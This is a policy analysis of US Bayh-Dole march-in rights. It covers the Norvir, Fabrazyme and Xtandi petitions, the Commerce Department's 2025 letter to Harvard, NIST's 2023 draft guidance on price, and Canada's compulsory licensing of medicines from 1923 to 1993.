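KEI and three other groups tried again in October 2012. They objected to the prices private insurers paid, and asked NIH to presume that a price was unreasonable if it was higher than the price in most other large, rich countries. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, refused a year later in NIH's *Determination in the Case of Norvir Manufactured by AbbVie* (2013). He rejected the proposed rule because a drug's price in another country depends on that country's whole health system. He added that Norvir's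 price had not risen since 2003.

Collins's best argument was that march-in would give a generic company very little. The six federally funded patents on Norvir were due to expire between December 2012 and July 2014. AbbVie, which had taken over Abbott's drug business, owned 11 more patents on the drug that came from private research, and some of those ran until 2025. The groups had also asked NIH to use the government's free licence. Collins replied that NIH was a research institution, not a drug manufacturer, and that this licence would not cover the privately funded patents either.

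### Fabrazyme and the shortage

The Fabrazyme case was mainly about a shortage, not price. Fabry disease is a rare inherited disorder that is fatal without treatment. Genzyme made Fabrazyme, the only approved US treatment, under an exclusive licence to an NIH-funded patent owned by the Mount Sinai School of Medicine. After a contamination problem, Genzyme began rationing the drug in 2009. According to a later lawsuit described in JURIST's *Class Action Asserts Patient Rights Violated* (2024), patients received between a third and a tenth of the normal dose.

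In August 2010 three patients asked the government to let other companies make Fabrazyme. KEI's *NIH rejects Fabrazyme March-In Petition* quotes them as saying their symptoms had worsened. They clearly had an unmet health need, but NIH refused the request that December because it thought a licence would not end the shortage. According to the patients' press release, *Fabrazyme* (2010), NIH reasoned that a new manufacturer could not get regulatory approval in time.

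NIH did require Mount Sinai and Genzyme to report on supplies every month and to tell it within two business days if anyone asked for a licence, according to its *2010 Request to HHS to Exercise its Bayh-Dole March-In Authority* (2013). Nobody asked for one, and by December 2012 Genzyme was supplying full doses to all its US patients. NIH closed the case two months later.

KEI complained that NIH would reconsider only for a company that could prove it could market a product. NIH said a manufacturer would only have had to express interest. Even so, few companies would spend years seeking approval for a drug they might not be allowed to sell, and NIH did not promise a licence to anyone who tried.

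### Xtandi and the remaining patent life

University of California scientists invented the prostate cancer drug Xtandi with grants from NIH and the Army. The drug could cost patients without insurance as much as $178,000 a year. In 2016 KEI and a cancer patients' group asked NIH and the Defense Department to march in because of the price, and both declined. NIH saw march-in as a remedy for shortages, not high prices, according to Pink Sheet's *Reining In "March In"* (2016).

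Two patients, Robert Sachs and Clare Love, petitioned for march-in on Xtandi in 2019 and again in November 2021. NIH refused in March 2023 (NIH, 2023). It said the university had achieved practical application because more than 200,000 people had taken the drug by 2021. It added that march-in would not be an effective way to lower the price, given the lengthy procedure and the remaining patent life.

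In an appeal that KEI published, the petitioners called it "ironic" that NIH had taken so long to decide and then found their request too late. They also pointed out that the patents listed for Xtandi would not expire until 2027. The procedure is slow, but NIH caused much of the delay. If it had started the procedure in March 2023, taken 15 months to decide and faced two years of appeals, a licence could have begun in mid-2026, leaving perhaps a year of generic sales. If it had started when the second petition arrived, generics could have gone on sale in early 2025, since regulators had already approved them.

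The health secretary, Xavier Becerra, upheld the refusal in February 2024, but in his letter, HHS (2024), he accepted "a need to evaluate how pricing may be a contributing factor" in march-in decisions. NIST had already published draft guidance on that question. The petitions did not bring a generic to market or lower Xtandi's price.

### Why the requests kept failing

In the price cases, NIH treated a product as available if patients could get it on the market. The Petrie-Flom Center's *How soon could President Biden enable generic competition to Xtandi* (2023) criticizes NIH for ignoring the phrase "on reasonable terms". The criticism is fair because a drug passes NIH's test at any price. Defenders of the refusals, such as the Bayh-Dole Coalition (2023), reply that Congress never meant march-in to control the prices of successful products.

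NIH's view that Congress should deal with drug prices is more convincing as policy than as law. Zerhouni feared that if NIH influenced one price, it could change the market for every product developed under the act, which is a good reason for caution. But Congress had already put "reasonable terms" in the statute and left the agencies to apply the phrase.

The delays would remain an obstacle even if agencies agreed to consider price. During the first Norvir case, NIH said it could not grant licences until Abbott had exhausted its appeals, according to Pink Sheet's *Abbott Norvir Compulsory Licensing Would Take Several Years, NIH Says*. A new manufacturer would then have needed regulatory approval.

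An agency that refuses a petition also avoids a long legal fight, because the Bayh-Dole Act lets patent owners sue over the agency's decision but gives petitioners no such right, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Catch-22 of Bayh-Dole March-In Rights* (2016) explains. As a result, no court tests the agency's reading of the law.

NIH's reasoning would best support march-in when patients are going without a product and an approved competitor could supply it at once if the patents did not prevent it. None of the CellPro, Fabrazyme and Xtandi requests met both conditions. CellPro had an approved device but could still sell it. Fabrazyme was scarce, but no other company was ready to make it. Xtandi had approved generics but was not in shortage.

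### Does the unused power still give leverage?

In 2009 officials at NIH, NASA and the Defense Department told GAO that they valued march-in power because the possibility of its use might make patent owners behave better, according to a GAO report reprinted in *Information Paper*, a background file on the Xtandi request. Energy Department officials disagreed, partly because no agency had ever used the power. All four agencies relied on the public and on competitors to report problems rather than looking for cases themselves.

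The Fabrazyme case best supports the leverage argument. Mount Sinai and Genzyme had to account for their supplies for two years after NIH turned down the petition. According to a KEI chronology, NIH also made Mount Sinai hold off enforcing a German injunction during the shortage. If so, NIH influenced the use of a foreign patent that it had no power to license through march-in. However, the chronology gives no details, and NIH's closing letter does not mention the injunction.

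The CellPro evidence is weaker. The device stayed on sale under a court order, on terms that Hopkins and Baxter had softened. KEI credits the petition with this, and it may well have encouraged them to soften the terms, but a judge might also have hesitated to ban the only approved device, whatever NIH was doing.

There is little sign that the threat of march-in restrains drug prices. Abbott kept its fivefold price increase, and NIH repeated for almost twenty years afterward that a high price did not justify march-in. A drug company could reasonably conclude that it only had to keep its product on the market to avoid march-in. The threat still seems to have some influence when a patent owner can't meet demand, because NIH has never ruled out acting in a shortage.

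### The Harvard letter

The earlier cases all began with a request from outside. On August 8, 2025, the Commerce Department acted on its own initiative. MBHB calls it the first time an agency had meaningfully invoked either march-in or the power to take title. In a letter to Harvard's president, Alan Garber, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a review of all the university's federally funded research and said the department was starting the march-in process. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* lists what Lutnick said the department would investigate:

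- failure to report inventions and claim the patents on time
- failure to give preference to US industry
- failure to take effective steps towards practical application

Harvard had until September 5 to list every patent that came from federal research grants and prove that it had complied with the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Lutnick's letter combined two powers. The first failure could let the government take title to a patent, but only the other two are grounds for march-in.

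Lutnick demanded that Harvard list its patents from research funded by any federal agency, although Commerce can march in only on inventions it funded itself. NIH alone provides about 43 percent of federal research money, so Commerce probably could not march in on many of the patents. March-in also requires findings about a particular invention, and Lutnick was still asking Harvard which patents it had, so in practice his demand was closer to an audit.

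The letter came during a much larger dispute. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (2026) reports that federal agencies put $9 billion of funding under review in March 2025, citing antisemitism on campus. In April the administration demanded oversight of Harvard's hiring, admissions and student discipline. Garber refused, the government froze the university's funding, and Harvard sued. Zhang's *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (2025) reports that Lutnick also said in September that taxpayers should get half the profit from university patents, and that he planned to send a similar letter to the University of California.

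The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which had welcomed the Xtandi refusal, said the government must apply the law evenly. Another patent-rights group, the Council for Innovation Promotion, warned that doubts about even one university's patents would discourage investors. MBHB argued that singling out Harvard would strengthen any claim it made for compensation for a taking. The university had more than 900 technology licences, and forced licences to competitors could reduce their value.

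Wilson Sonsini was less worried about the commercial effect. It noted that few, if any, products on the market depend only on federally funded inventions, and that appeals would delay march-in. This is reassuring about march-in, but less so about the threat to take title, because Harvard would then lose the patent itself.

Zhang reported that Harvard had not issued a response by late October 2025. As of early December 2026, neither Commerce nor Harvard appears to have announced a forced licence, a transfer of title or an end to the review.

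The government has had setbacks in other parts of the dispute. Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Antisemitism Case Against Harvard* reports that a federal judge threw out the government's antisemitism suit for lack of evidence of current civil rights violations. A suit over admissions records failed because the government had skipped required steps before suing, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Harvard Admissions Data Suit For Now*. Commerce would invite a similar objection if it tried to license a Harvard patent without the consultation and formal notice that the march-in regulation requires.

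## Price as a ground for march-in: the 2023 draft guidance

NIH had refused to treat a high price as a reason to march in, but in December 2023 the Biden administration published draft guidance that would have let agencies consider price. NIST never finalized it. The underlying legal dispute is over the phrase "available to the public on reasonable terms" in the Bayh-Dole Act's definition of practical application.

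### Whether "reasonable terms" includes the price

The argument for including price starts with the ordinary meaning of the statute's words. The public buys products, not patent licences, and price is usually the most important term of a sale. Peter Arno, a health economist, and Michael Davis, a law professor, argued this in a 2001 law review article and again in the Washington Post in March 2002.

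Two weeks later, Bayh and Dole (2002), the two senators behind the act, replied in *Our Law Helps Patients Get New Drugs Sooner* that the law "makes no reference to a reasonable price" and that they had left it out on purpose. They said they had wanted to draw companies into working with public researchers, because industry has to spend at least $10 on development for every $1 the government spends on research.

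This letter, which opponents of price-based march-in still rely on, is weaker evidence than it looks. The senators wrote it 22 years after the act passed, and US courts generally give little weight to what legislators say about a law so long afterwards. Schouten (2024), in *KEI Comment 4*, adds that both men were working as lobbyists by then, and that Dole had appeared in Viagra commercials for Pfizer. The letter also misdescribes the act by saying that the government can step in only when a company has failed to commercialize an invention. The second ground, on health and safety needs, has no such limit.

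Supporters of march-in also make a weak argument about Bayh. Arno and Ardizonne (2024), in *A Post letter to the editor is partly to blame*, say that Bayh asked the government in 1997 to use march-in to address drug prices. They probably mean the CellPro petition, which was mainly about patients' access to a device.

The bill's history is more useful. Schouten compared how 12 bills from 1977 to 1980 defined "practical application". Four would have let an owner meet the definition by making the benefits available "either on reasonable terms or through reasonable licensing arrangements". The bills that Bayh and Dole sponsored, like the final act, did not include the licensing option. Since some legislators listed licensing arrangements separately, "reasonable terms" on its own most naturally means the terms on which the public gets the product. Schouten also says that Congress deliberately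 chose the phrase to cover both licensing and prices, but the comparison does not show why Congress chose the final wording.

The best argument against including price comes from the rest of the act. The first ground depends on whether the owner has taken "effective steps" towards practical application, which fits an undeveloped invention much better than a product already on sale. The act also has no standard for a reasonable price, and it would be odd for Congress to give agencies a say over the price of every federally funded product through a definition that never mentions price. In Senate testimony, Mossoff (2024) called the price reading a mistake that professors and activists had repeated for about two decades. NIH long shared the narrower view. According to JD Supra, a NIST discussion paper noted that NIH and both senators had understood "reasonable terms" to mean licensing terms.

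Schouten also describes an early case in which an agency did bargain over price. Under the original act, a funding recipient could grant exclusive rights for only five years after a product reached the market, unless the agency agreed to a longer period. The health department used its power to approve an extension to get a lower price for the cancer drug cisplatin, and Congress removed the five-year limit in 1984. The cisplatin bargain suggests that price was a legitimate concern under the act, but the removal of the limit could mean that Congress did not want agencies to pursue it.

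On balance, the wording favours including price. Bayh and Dole said they never intended the government to set prices, and this reading would not let an agency do so. The agency could only license a competitor and hope that competition brought the price down.

### The 2021 proposal

On January 4, 2021, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, NIST proposed a rule that would have barred agencies from marching in "exclusively" because of a company's pricing decisions. Agencies could still have considered price alongside another problem, such as a shortage.

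NIST received 81,253 submissions on the proposed rule, and the largest share concerned this provision. In July 2021 President Biden directed NIST to consider dropping it. NIST's final rule, *Rights to Federally Funded Inventions and Licensing of Government Owned Inventions* (2023), left it out. NIST said the comments raised questions that needed more thought, and that it would work on a framework to help agencies decide when to march in. Dropping the provision gave agencies no new power over prices.

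### The three steps in the draft

The White House announced the draft framework on December 7, 2023. Officials from ten agencies had worked on it with NIST. In the framework, the government specifically said for the first time that "price can be a factor" in deciding whether the public has access to a drug, according to A&O Shearman's *Biden Administration Releases New Proposed Framework for the Exercise of "March-In" Rights*. The Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024) notes that even a final version would have lacked the force of law.

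Under NIST's draft, an agency would ask three questions:

1. Does the Bayh-Dole Act apply to the invention?
2. Does at least one of the four statutory grounds apply?
3. Would march-in serve the aims of the act?

Price could count under two of the grounds for march-in. Under the practical application ground, the agency could ask what a product cost and whether a high price had limited it to "a narrow set of consumers or customers". The company could then try to justify the price. The test was stricter under the health and safety ground. The agency would ask whether the company was exploiting a health or safety need by charging a price that was "extreme and unjustified given the totality of circumstances". A sudden price rise during a disaster was the obvious example, but a product's initial price could also qualify.

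An agency that found a price unreasonable could still decide at the third step not to march in. It would have to consider whether another company could make the product in time, whether other patents stood in the way, and whether there was a quicker solution. It would also consider whether march-in would make companies avoid federally funded research.

Under the draft, NIH would have had reason in 2004 to look at the fivefold rise in Norvir's price. But the obstacles it cited in 2013, the expiring federal patents and AbbVie's private ones, would still have weighed against march-in at the third step, so NIH might have reached the same decision for different reasons.

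### Eight scenarios, two of them about price

NIST illustrated the draft with eight invented scenarios.

| Product | Problem | Ground | Is the product's price an issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis compound | The licensee seems to have dropped it in favour of its own drug | Practical application | No |
| 3-D printing for construction | A start-up has no product on sale yet | Practical application | No |
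| Reflective coating for road signs | The manufacturer can't meet demand | Health or safety | No |
| Antibody for a rare disease | A flood has stopped production at the only factory | Health or safety | No |
| Household water filter | The price has risen 1,000 percent | Health or safety | Yes |
| Face mask in a pandemic | The price has risen 400 percent | Practical application, and health or safety | Yes |
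| Safety transceiver for cars | Carmakers must install it but can't get enough | Public use under federal regulations | No |
| Alzheimer's compound | The licensee makes it in Switzerland without a waiver | US manufacturing | No |

In the water filter scenario, studies link a pesticide in well water to a tenfold increase in childhood cancers. Only one company's filter can remove even traces of the pesticide. Demand jumps, but the company doesn't increase production, and the price rises 1,000 percent in three months. Three other manufacturers want to make the filter. The case for march-in would be stronger if the company had raised its price just to profit from the emergency, and weaker if a shortage of raw materials had pushed up prices across the market, presumably because new manufacturers would face the same shortage.

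The mask company raises its price fivefold within weeks and threatens to sue competitors as soon as its patent is granted. The agency would compare the price with the prices of other masks and with the cost of developing and making the company's mask. The agency might also buy or make masks itself.

Both scenarios combine an emergency, a sudden price rise and unmet demand. In most disputes about medicines, by contrast, a company launches a drug at a very high price, has plenty of it to sell, and keeps the price high for years. Price does not appear in any of the three drug scenarios, which GAO found notable because drug prices had dominated the public debate. For simplicity, NIST also assumed in every scenario that a new manufacturer would need only federally funded patents, which is rarely true for drugs.

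NIST never defined an unreasonable price or explained how an agency would decide that a price was unreasonably limiting access. KEI's director criticized NIST for not comparing US prices with those abroad. That comparison would be simple, but it could make many drugs look overpriced. GAO cites a study for the health department that found US prices for brand-name drugs in 2022 were at least 3.22 times those in comparable countries. An agency could instead compare the price with the company's costs, but it would then have to decide how much to allow for failed drugs, the same problem that makes compensation under Section 1498 hard to predict.

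### What happened to the draft

NIST took comments until February 2024. GAO, which reviewed the draft two years later, counted 51,762 comments for or against it, about 91 percent of them in favour. Most supporters wanted cheaper prescription drugs.

That figure reflects organized campaigns more than public opinion. About 98 percent of the comments copied one of nine form letters, and 42,587 of them copied the same letter in favour. A letter about Maryland's drug industry made up 3,241 of the 4,425 opposing comments. Of the 1,022 comments that people or organizations wrote themselves, 656 (about 64 percent) supported the draft.

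All 52 comments from universities opposed the draft guidance. In 29 of them, universities said companies might stop licensing university inventions, and in 32 they mentioned the risk to their own licensing income. Universities have a financial interest in the outcome, but they also negotiate these licences and know what companies ask for.

The agencies also disagreed, and some officials in the four departments GAO interviewed opposed considering price because they thought it would make federally funded inventions harder to commercialize. NIST circulated a revised draft after the comments and revised it again in August 2024 in response to further objections. In December 2025 NIST officials told GAO that they had no date for finishing the guidance, citing the lack of consensus and the need to consider the new administration's priorities.

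The Trump administration has not formally dropped the draft either. The American Institute of Physics reports that the Bayh-Dole Coalition asked the president to reverse it in March 2025, but that the administration had not rescinded it when Lutnick sent his letter to Harvard that August. The law firm Jones Day's *Unintended Consequences* (2026) still described the guidance as "yet-to-be-finalized" in March 2026. No withdrawal or replacement appears to have followed by early December. The Council for Innovation Promotion's *C4IP Coalition Updates* (2026), a round-up of patent news for October, mentions neither, which is weak evidence that neither had happened by then.

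Agencies are therefore in much the same legal position as before 2021. No regulation requires or forbids them to consider price. An agency could try to march in over a price, but it would probably have to defend its reading of "reasonable terms" in the Court of Federal Claims.

### How many drugs march-in could reach

Three studies have estimated how many drugs price-based march-in could affect. They all looked for patents that disclose federal funding, but they covered different periods and used different tests.

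The three sources are a February 2024 memorandum by the Congressional Research Service, *An Examination of March-in Rights and Drug Products with Government-Interest Patents* (Holtkamp, Oliver and Scott, 2024), and *Using Bayh-Dole Act March-In Rights to Lower US Drug Prices* (Ouellette and Sampat, 2024).

| Study | What it covered | At least one federally funded patent | Only federally funded patents |
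|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service memorandum | Approved drugs with such a patent still in force | 39 drugs | Not reported by GAO |
| Holtkamp and colleagues | Approved drugs with such a patent still in force | 39 drugs, sold as 63 products | 13 products |
| Ouellette and Sampat | 883 new drugs approved from 1985 to 2022 | 68 drugs (8 percent) | 18 drugs (2 percent) |

Holtkamp and colleagues counted each strength and form of a drug as a separate product. The 883 drugs in the third study are new active ingredients with at least one patent on the drug regulator's official list, according to an earlier version of that study, *The Feasibility of Using Bayh-Dole March-In Rights to Lower Drug Prices*.

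The two best-known counts, 39 and 18 drugs, measure different things. The 39 each had at least one federally funded patent in force at the time of the study, and often had private patents too. The 18 had no private patents that could have blocked a generic. They come from 38 years of approvals and include drugs whose patents expired long ago, so they are not simply a subset of the 39. Ouellette and Sampat found 68 drugs when they required only at least one federally funded patent.

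Their stricter test is the better guide to how often march-in alone could bring in a generic. When they also counted later approvals, such as new versions of existing drugs, the share with only federally funded patents fell to about 1 percent. This may be slightly too low, because a generic company can sometimes design around a minor private patent. Missing funding disclosures would also make the counts too low. But the figures could overstate march-in's reach, because some patents that disclose federal money aren't subject inventions, and a drug with the right patents might still not meet any of the four grounds. All three studies cover only conventional chemical drugs, not biological medicines such as Fabrazyme.

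A small number of drugs can still cost a lot, as Xtandi does. But march-in could not lower drug prices in general, even if every agency accepted price as a valid reason to use it.

Price-based march-in could also affect other industries. GAO found 129,643 US patents that disclosed federal funding, from applications filed between 2000 and 2024. More than a third covered medical and biomedical technologies, and the rest ranged from optics to computing. GAO found no study of how many patents a typical product outside medicine has, or how often they mix public and private funding, so nobody can make a comparable estimate for those industries.

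### Would it deter companies from licensing?

Universities mainly object that companies and investors would avoid federally funded inventions if an agency could later license a competitor because of the product's price. Start-ups would be most at risk, since many have little to offer investors beyond the patents they license from a university.

This is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it, because no agency has ever marched in. GAO concluded that it could discuss only hypothetical effects. Even a fall in licensing would not show how much innovation had been lost. GAO cites research finding that companies without patents produce more than half of new product innovation.

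The closest precedent is a "reasonable pricing clause" that NIH introduced in 1989 for products from some of its research collaborations with companies. NIH could ask a company to show that its price bore a reasonable relationship to the public investment and to people's health needs. The clause addressed the complaint, usually called "pay twice", that Americans fund a drug's research and then pay a high price for it. According to *Public research funding and pharmaceutical prices*, NIH dropped the clause in 1995 amid worries about how to define a reasonable price, how to enforce the rule and whether it would harm innovation. The decision shows that officials took the risk to innovation seriously, but it doesn't show how many companies the clause deterred. Companies also accepted the clause at the outset, whereas an agency would march in only on particular products.

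Some opponents argue, as the Maryland letter did, that march-in would have little or no effect on the cost of medicines but would hold back research. These claims don't fit together well, because if private patents keep generics out even after march-in, the owner loses little and has less reason to abandon the project. Both could still be true if investors overestimated the risk, or if the damage fell mainly on start-ups without private patents.

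The size of the effect also depends on how likely investors think march-in is. If they see a 5 percent chance that it will halve a drug's profits, expected profits fall by 2.5 percent. A company might then offer the university a slightly lower royalty instead of giving up the licence. The university would earn less, but the drug could still reach patients. If investors thought the chance was 50 percent, expected profits would fall by a quarter, and many more projects might stop.

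NIST did not define an unreasonable price, which matters to companies as well as patients. A rule limited to sudden price rises in an emergency would probably deter few companies, because few rely on such rises when deciding whether to license an invention. An open-ended power to judge launch prices would worry investors more, even if agencies rarely used it.

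## Canada's compulsory licences for medicines, 1923 to 1993

No US agency has used march-in rights because of a price, so both sides can only predict how such licences would affect prices and research. Canada has experience with compulsory licences. From 1969 it let generic companies sell patented medicines almost on request, for a royalty of 4 percent. An official inquiry estimated that this saved C$211 million in 1983. Parliament restricted the licences in 1987 and abolished them in 1993, and the drug companies promised to do more research in Canada.

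| Law | What a licence allowed | When a generic could go on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | Making the medicine's active ingredient in Canada | As soon as the company had a licence and safety approval |
| 1969 | Importing the ingredient as well | The same |
| 1987 | Either | Seven years after approval of the patented drug if the ingredient was made in Canada, ten if it was imported |
| 1993 | No new licences | When the patents expired |

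### A right that few companies could use

Canada's early patent laws were meant to encourage local industry. Under the 1869 act, owners lost their patent if they had not started making the invention in Canada within three years, according to Zischka, Ing and Chung's *Watch Out! Compulsory Licensing Lurks Around Global Corners*. From 1903, the Commissioner of Patents could order a licence instead if the owner had neglected or refused to meet the public's reasonable needs.

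In 1923 Parliament removed that condition for food and medicine, so a company could get a licence to manufacture a patented drug without showing that the owner had done anything wrong. Britain had introduced a similar rule in 1919.

A licensee had to make the active ingredient, the chemical that treats the illness, in Canada. Harry Eastman, the economist who later led the official inquiry, explains in *Pharmaceutical Price Review in Canada* (Eastman, 1994) that the Canadian market was too small for this to be profitable. Suppose a chemical plant costs C$2 million a year to run. If it makes one tonne of a drug a year for Canada, each kilogram costs C$2,000. If a foreign plant with the same costs makes 20 tonnes for the world market, each kilogram costs C$100. Patent owners usually imported the ingredient in bulk and made only the tablets in Canada, so a licensee would have had higher costs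 than the company it was trying to undercut.

Nobody applied for a licence until 1949. By 1969 companies had made 49 applications and received 22 licences.

Three official inquiries in the 1960s found that Canadian drug prices were too high. In June 1969 Parliament responded by letting licensees import the ingredient or the finished medicine. The Commissioner received 90 licence applications in the next 16 months, nearly twice as many as in the previous 46 years.

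### Applying for a licence

Anyone could apply, and most applicants were generic companies. One early applicant, Frank W. Horner, wanted to sell diazepam, the tranquillizer that Hoffmann-La Roche sold as Valium. Applicants named the patents, their foreign supplier and their planned prices, and swore that the facts were true. They then sent a copy of the application to the patent owner, who had two months to object. The health department could also comment, but apparently never did, according to *The Amended Canadian Patent Act* (Chromecek, 1987).

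The Commissioner had to decide within 18 months after the owner received the application. After six months the applicant could ask for an interim licence. In a sample of successful applications from 1969 to 1977, the whole process took an average of 9.6 months.

The law required the Commissioner to grant the licence unless there was "good reason" not to. Patent owners almost never showed one. They lost when they argued that their prices were already reasonable or that the applicant couldn't make a reliable product. Chromecek reports that the applicant's bankruptcy was a good enough reason, but that even a material misrepresentation in the application was not. The courts consistently supported the Commissioner. Under march-in, by contrast, the agency must establish one of four grounds before it can act.

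A licensed company still needed a Notice of Compliance, the health department's approval to sell a drug. Licences were non-exclusive, so several companies could compete with the patent owner and with each other. By the end of 1978, eleven companies had licences for diazepam.

The Commissioner issued 227 licences for medicines between 1970 and 1978, although some companies needed more than one for the same drug. Zischka and colleagues report more than a thousand applications for compulsory licences before the 1990s, most of them successful. These covered all kinds of inventions, but most were probably for medicines, because the general rules on abuse of patents, which applied to all industries, led to only 53 applications and 11 licences between 1935 and January 1970.

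Many licences never led to a product. By 1983 the Commissioner had licensed 70 drugs, but generic companies were selling only 32 of them under these licences, according to *Le rapport de la Commission d'enquête sur l'industrie pharmaceutique* (Eastman, 1985).

### How "due reward" became 4 percent

The statute required the Commissioner to seek the "lowest possible price" for the public, but also to give the patent owner "due reward for the research leading to the invention". It gave no figure for this reward, so the Commissioner set one in the diazepam case and then applied it to almost every other drug.

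In that decision, the Commissioner assumed that a willing owner and a willing licensee would normally agree on a royalty of about 10 percent of the licensee's sales. But the statute rewarded only research "leading to the invention", so the Commissioner made a deduction for the owner's later spending and set the rate at 4 percent. He gave no calculation to show why it should be 4 percent rather than 3 or 6, and Chromecek calls the origins of the rate unclear.

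Suppose the patent owner sells a pack of tablets for C$100. In 1983 generics cost on average 51 percent of the brand-name price, so the generic version sells for C$51. The generic company pays the patent owner a royalty of 4 percent of that price, or C$2.04. The buyer saves C$49, and the owner may lose a C$100 sale. If two companies own patents on the drug, they get C$1.02 each. An owner with several patents gets no more than an owner with one, but the royalty continues until the last of the licensed patents expires.

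This made licensing simple for drugs with many patents, because nobody had to work out what each patent was worth. It was also a crude way to reward research. Companies often patent a drug before the large clinical trials, which are usually the most expensive part of developing it. The Commissioner did not count that spending, so a drug that was expensive to test earned the same rate as one that was cheap to test.

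In 1985 the Federal Court of Appeal said the Commissioner should set a fair royalty in each case, using evidence from both sides. By then the flat rate had been in use for about fifteen years.

### What happened to prices

The 1969 law might have had much less effect if the provinces, which run public health care in Canada, had not changed their own rules. Doctors usually prescribed a drug by its brand name, and outside Alberta the pharmacist generally had to supply that brand. During the 1970s most provinces allowed pharmacists to substitute a cheaper equivalent. For patients on its public drug plan, Ontario also paid pharmacists only the price of the cheapest listed version.

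In *Controlling the Cost of Drugs*, Fulda and Dickens compared the prices of 16 drugs in Canada and the United States. Between 1970 and 1974, the average price fell by 39 percent in Canada and 1.4 percent in the United States.

Comparing the same drugs in both countries is sensible, because if prices had fallen just because the drugs were getting older, American prices should have fallen too. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the federal licences from that of the provincial programmes, and Fulda and Dickens say only that the programmes "may have contributed" to the decline. The two probably depended on each other, because a pharmacist could not switch to a generic that patents kept off the market, and a licensed generic would sell poorly if pharmacists could not supply it. Sixteen selected drugs also can't show how Canada's total drug spending changed.

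The Eastman inquiry produced a broader estimate, with help from a background study, Consumer and Corporate Affairs Canada's *U.S./Canada cost comparisons* (1985), which compared spending on specific drugs in the two countries. The inquiry took the 32 drugs that generic companies were selling under licence in 1983 and compared what pharmacies and hospitals paid for them with what they would have paid if these drugs had cost as much, relative to American prices, as drugs without licences did. For example, if drugs without licences cost 80 percent of the American price, a licensed drug that cost $10 in the United States would have cost $8 in Canada. If buyers paid $5 on average, the licence saved them $3.

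This gave a saving of C$211 million in a market of about C$1.56 billion. Without the licences, Canada's drug bill would have been about C$1.77 billion, so the licences cut it by about 12 percent.

Only a small part of that saving came directly from people buying generics. Generic companies sold C$46 million of the 32 drugs, out of total sales of C$217 million. The same quantity would have cost about C$90 million at brand-name prices, so switching saved roughly C$44 million. The other C$167 million, nearly four-fifths of the estimate, depends on the assumption that brand-name prices would have been much higher without competition.

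That assumption is plausible, since a company facing a half-price competitor has good reason to lower its price. But it makes the total less certain than the precise figure the report describes. Licensed drugs were mostly big sellers, and their Canadian prices might have differed from American ones even without licensing. The estimate could also be too low, because the comparison misses any saving from patent owners keeping the prices of other drugs down to discourage licence applications.

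### The patent owners' complaint

Patent owners said that the Commissioner had achieved the "lowest possible price" and neglected the "due reward". Chromecek describes this view as widely accepted in the industry and adds that the licences apparently contributed to job losses and the closure of Canadian research laboratories.

Eastman found little sign of damage to the industry as a whole. From 1968 to 1982, drug companies' after-tax profits on capital were higher than those of Canadian manufacturers in general, and more stable than those of most other industries. The return on shareholders' money was lower than in the American drug industry, but had been catching up since 1978. Some companies lost profits because of the licences, but high profits at others made up for this.

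Employment in Canada's pharmaceutical industry also grew, from 12,645 people in 1969 to 15,707 in 1982. Generic companies employed only about 1,300 of the 15,707, so more than half of the new jobs were at other companies. Between 1967 and 1982 the industry's workforce grew by 28.8 percent in Canada and 22.6 percent in the United States.

These figures are stronger evidence against the claim that licensing was ruining the industry than against the complaint about research. Companies in Canada spent 21 percent of their sales on promotion and about 4.5 percent on research and development, where the worldwide figure was 10 percent. The low research spending is consistent with the complaint, but it doesn't show that licences were the cause, because multinational companies may prefer to keep their laboratories near their headquarters.

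Canada was also too small to have much effect on research elsewhere. As Eastman pointed out, companies plan research around the profits they expect worldwide. Canada could therefore pay less for its medicines and still get nearly all the new ones. The United States could not count on the same result, because its market provides a much larger share of the profits that pay for research. The Canadian record is good evidence that licences can lower prices, but weak evidence that a large country could use them as freely without losing new drugs.

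The inquiry favoured keeping the licences. It argued that without them, a very profitable drug leads rival companies to develop a version just different enough to avoid the patent, then spend heavily on advertising it. This competition does little to lower prices. A licence lets a rival sell the same drug without paying to develop a substitute.

### Four years alone on the market and a 14 percent royalty

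As a compromise, Eastman proposed giving a company with a new drug four years without generic competition, starting when it received approval to sell the drug. After that, generic companies could enter the market but would pay a higher royalty.

The new royalty would be 14 percent. Ten percentage points matched the report's estimate of the share of sales that the drug industry spent on research worldwide. The other four were for promotion, because generic companies benefited when patent owners persuaded doctors to prescribe a drug. On the C$51 generic, the royalty would be C$7.14 instead of C$2.04.

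Generic companies would pay this money into a common fund, which would pay more to patent owners that did more research in Canada. Suppose generic companies sold C$5 million of drugs under one owner's patents in 1983. At 4 percent, the owner would have received C$200,000. Under the proposal, it would have received about C$329,000 if it did no research in Canada, C$700,000 if it spent the industry average of 4.5 percent of sales, and C$1.15 million if it spent 10 percent.

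The report estimated that buyers would have paid C$26.6 million or C$30.6 million more in 1983, depending on how the patent owners reacted. That would have reduced the C$211 million saving by about an eighth to a seventh. But the estimates left out the cost of keeping generics off the market for four years, and the report warned that nobody could predict how companies would respond.

### The 1987 law

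The Conservative government kept the idea of an exclusivity period but made it much longer than four years. Under Bill C-22, which became law in November 1987, a generic company normally had to wait seven years after the patented drug was approved before using a licence if it made the ingredient in Canada, or ten years if it imported the ingredient. Generics already on the market could stay. The law did not create the research fund or change the 4 percent royalty.

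Most generic companies imported their ingredients, so the usual wait was ten years. Eastman notes that, because approval took so long, ten years of exclusivity gave a drug about as much protection on average as the 20-year life of its first patent. The 1987 law therefore removed much of the value of a licence for most new drugs more than five years before Parliament abolished compulsory licensing.

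The rules favoured Canadian inventions. If a company invented and developed a drug in Canada, nobody could get a licence to import it. According to Smith's *Patent Protection for Pharmaceutical Products in Canada* (2000), others could get a licence to manufacture it after seven years, but only if the inventor had failed to make it in Canada for the Canadian market.

The bill took more than 15 months to pass because the Senate, where the opposition Liberals had a majority, feared a large rise in drug prices. Many senators also suspected that the United States had demanded the change in free trade negotiations. The government denied a direct connection.

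To limit the price rises, the law set up the Patented Medicine Prices Review Board. The board checks manufacturers' prices for patented drugs and can act if it finds one "excessive". Under its early guidelines, the price of a drug already on sale could not rise faster than general inflation. Most new drugs could not cost more than existing treatments for the same disease. A breakthrough drug could cost as much as its median price in seven other countries or as much as existing treatments, whichever was higher.

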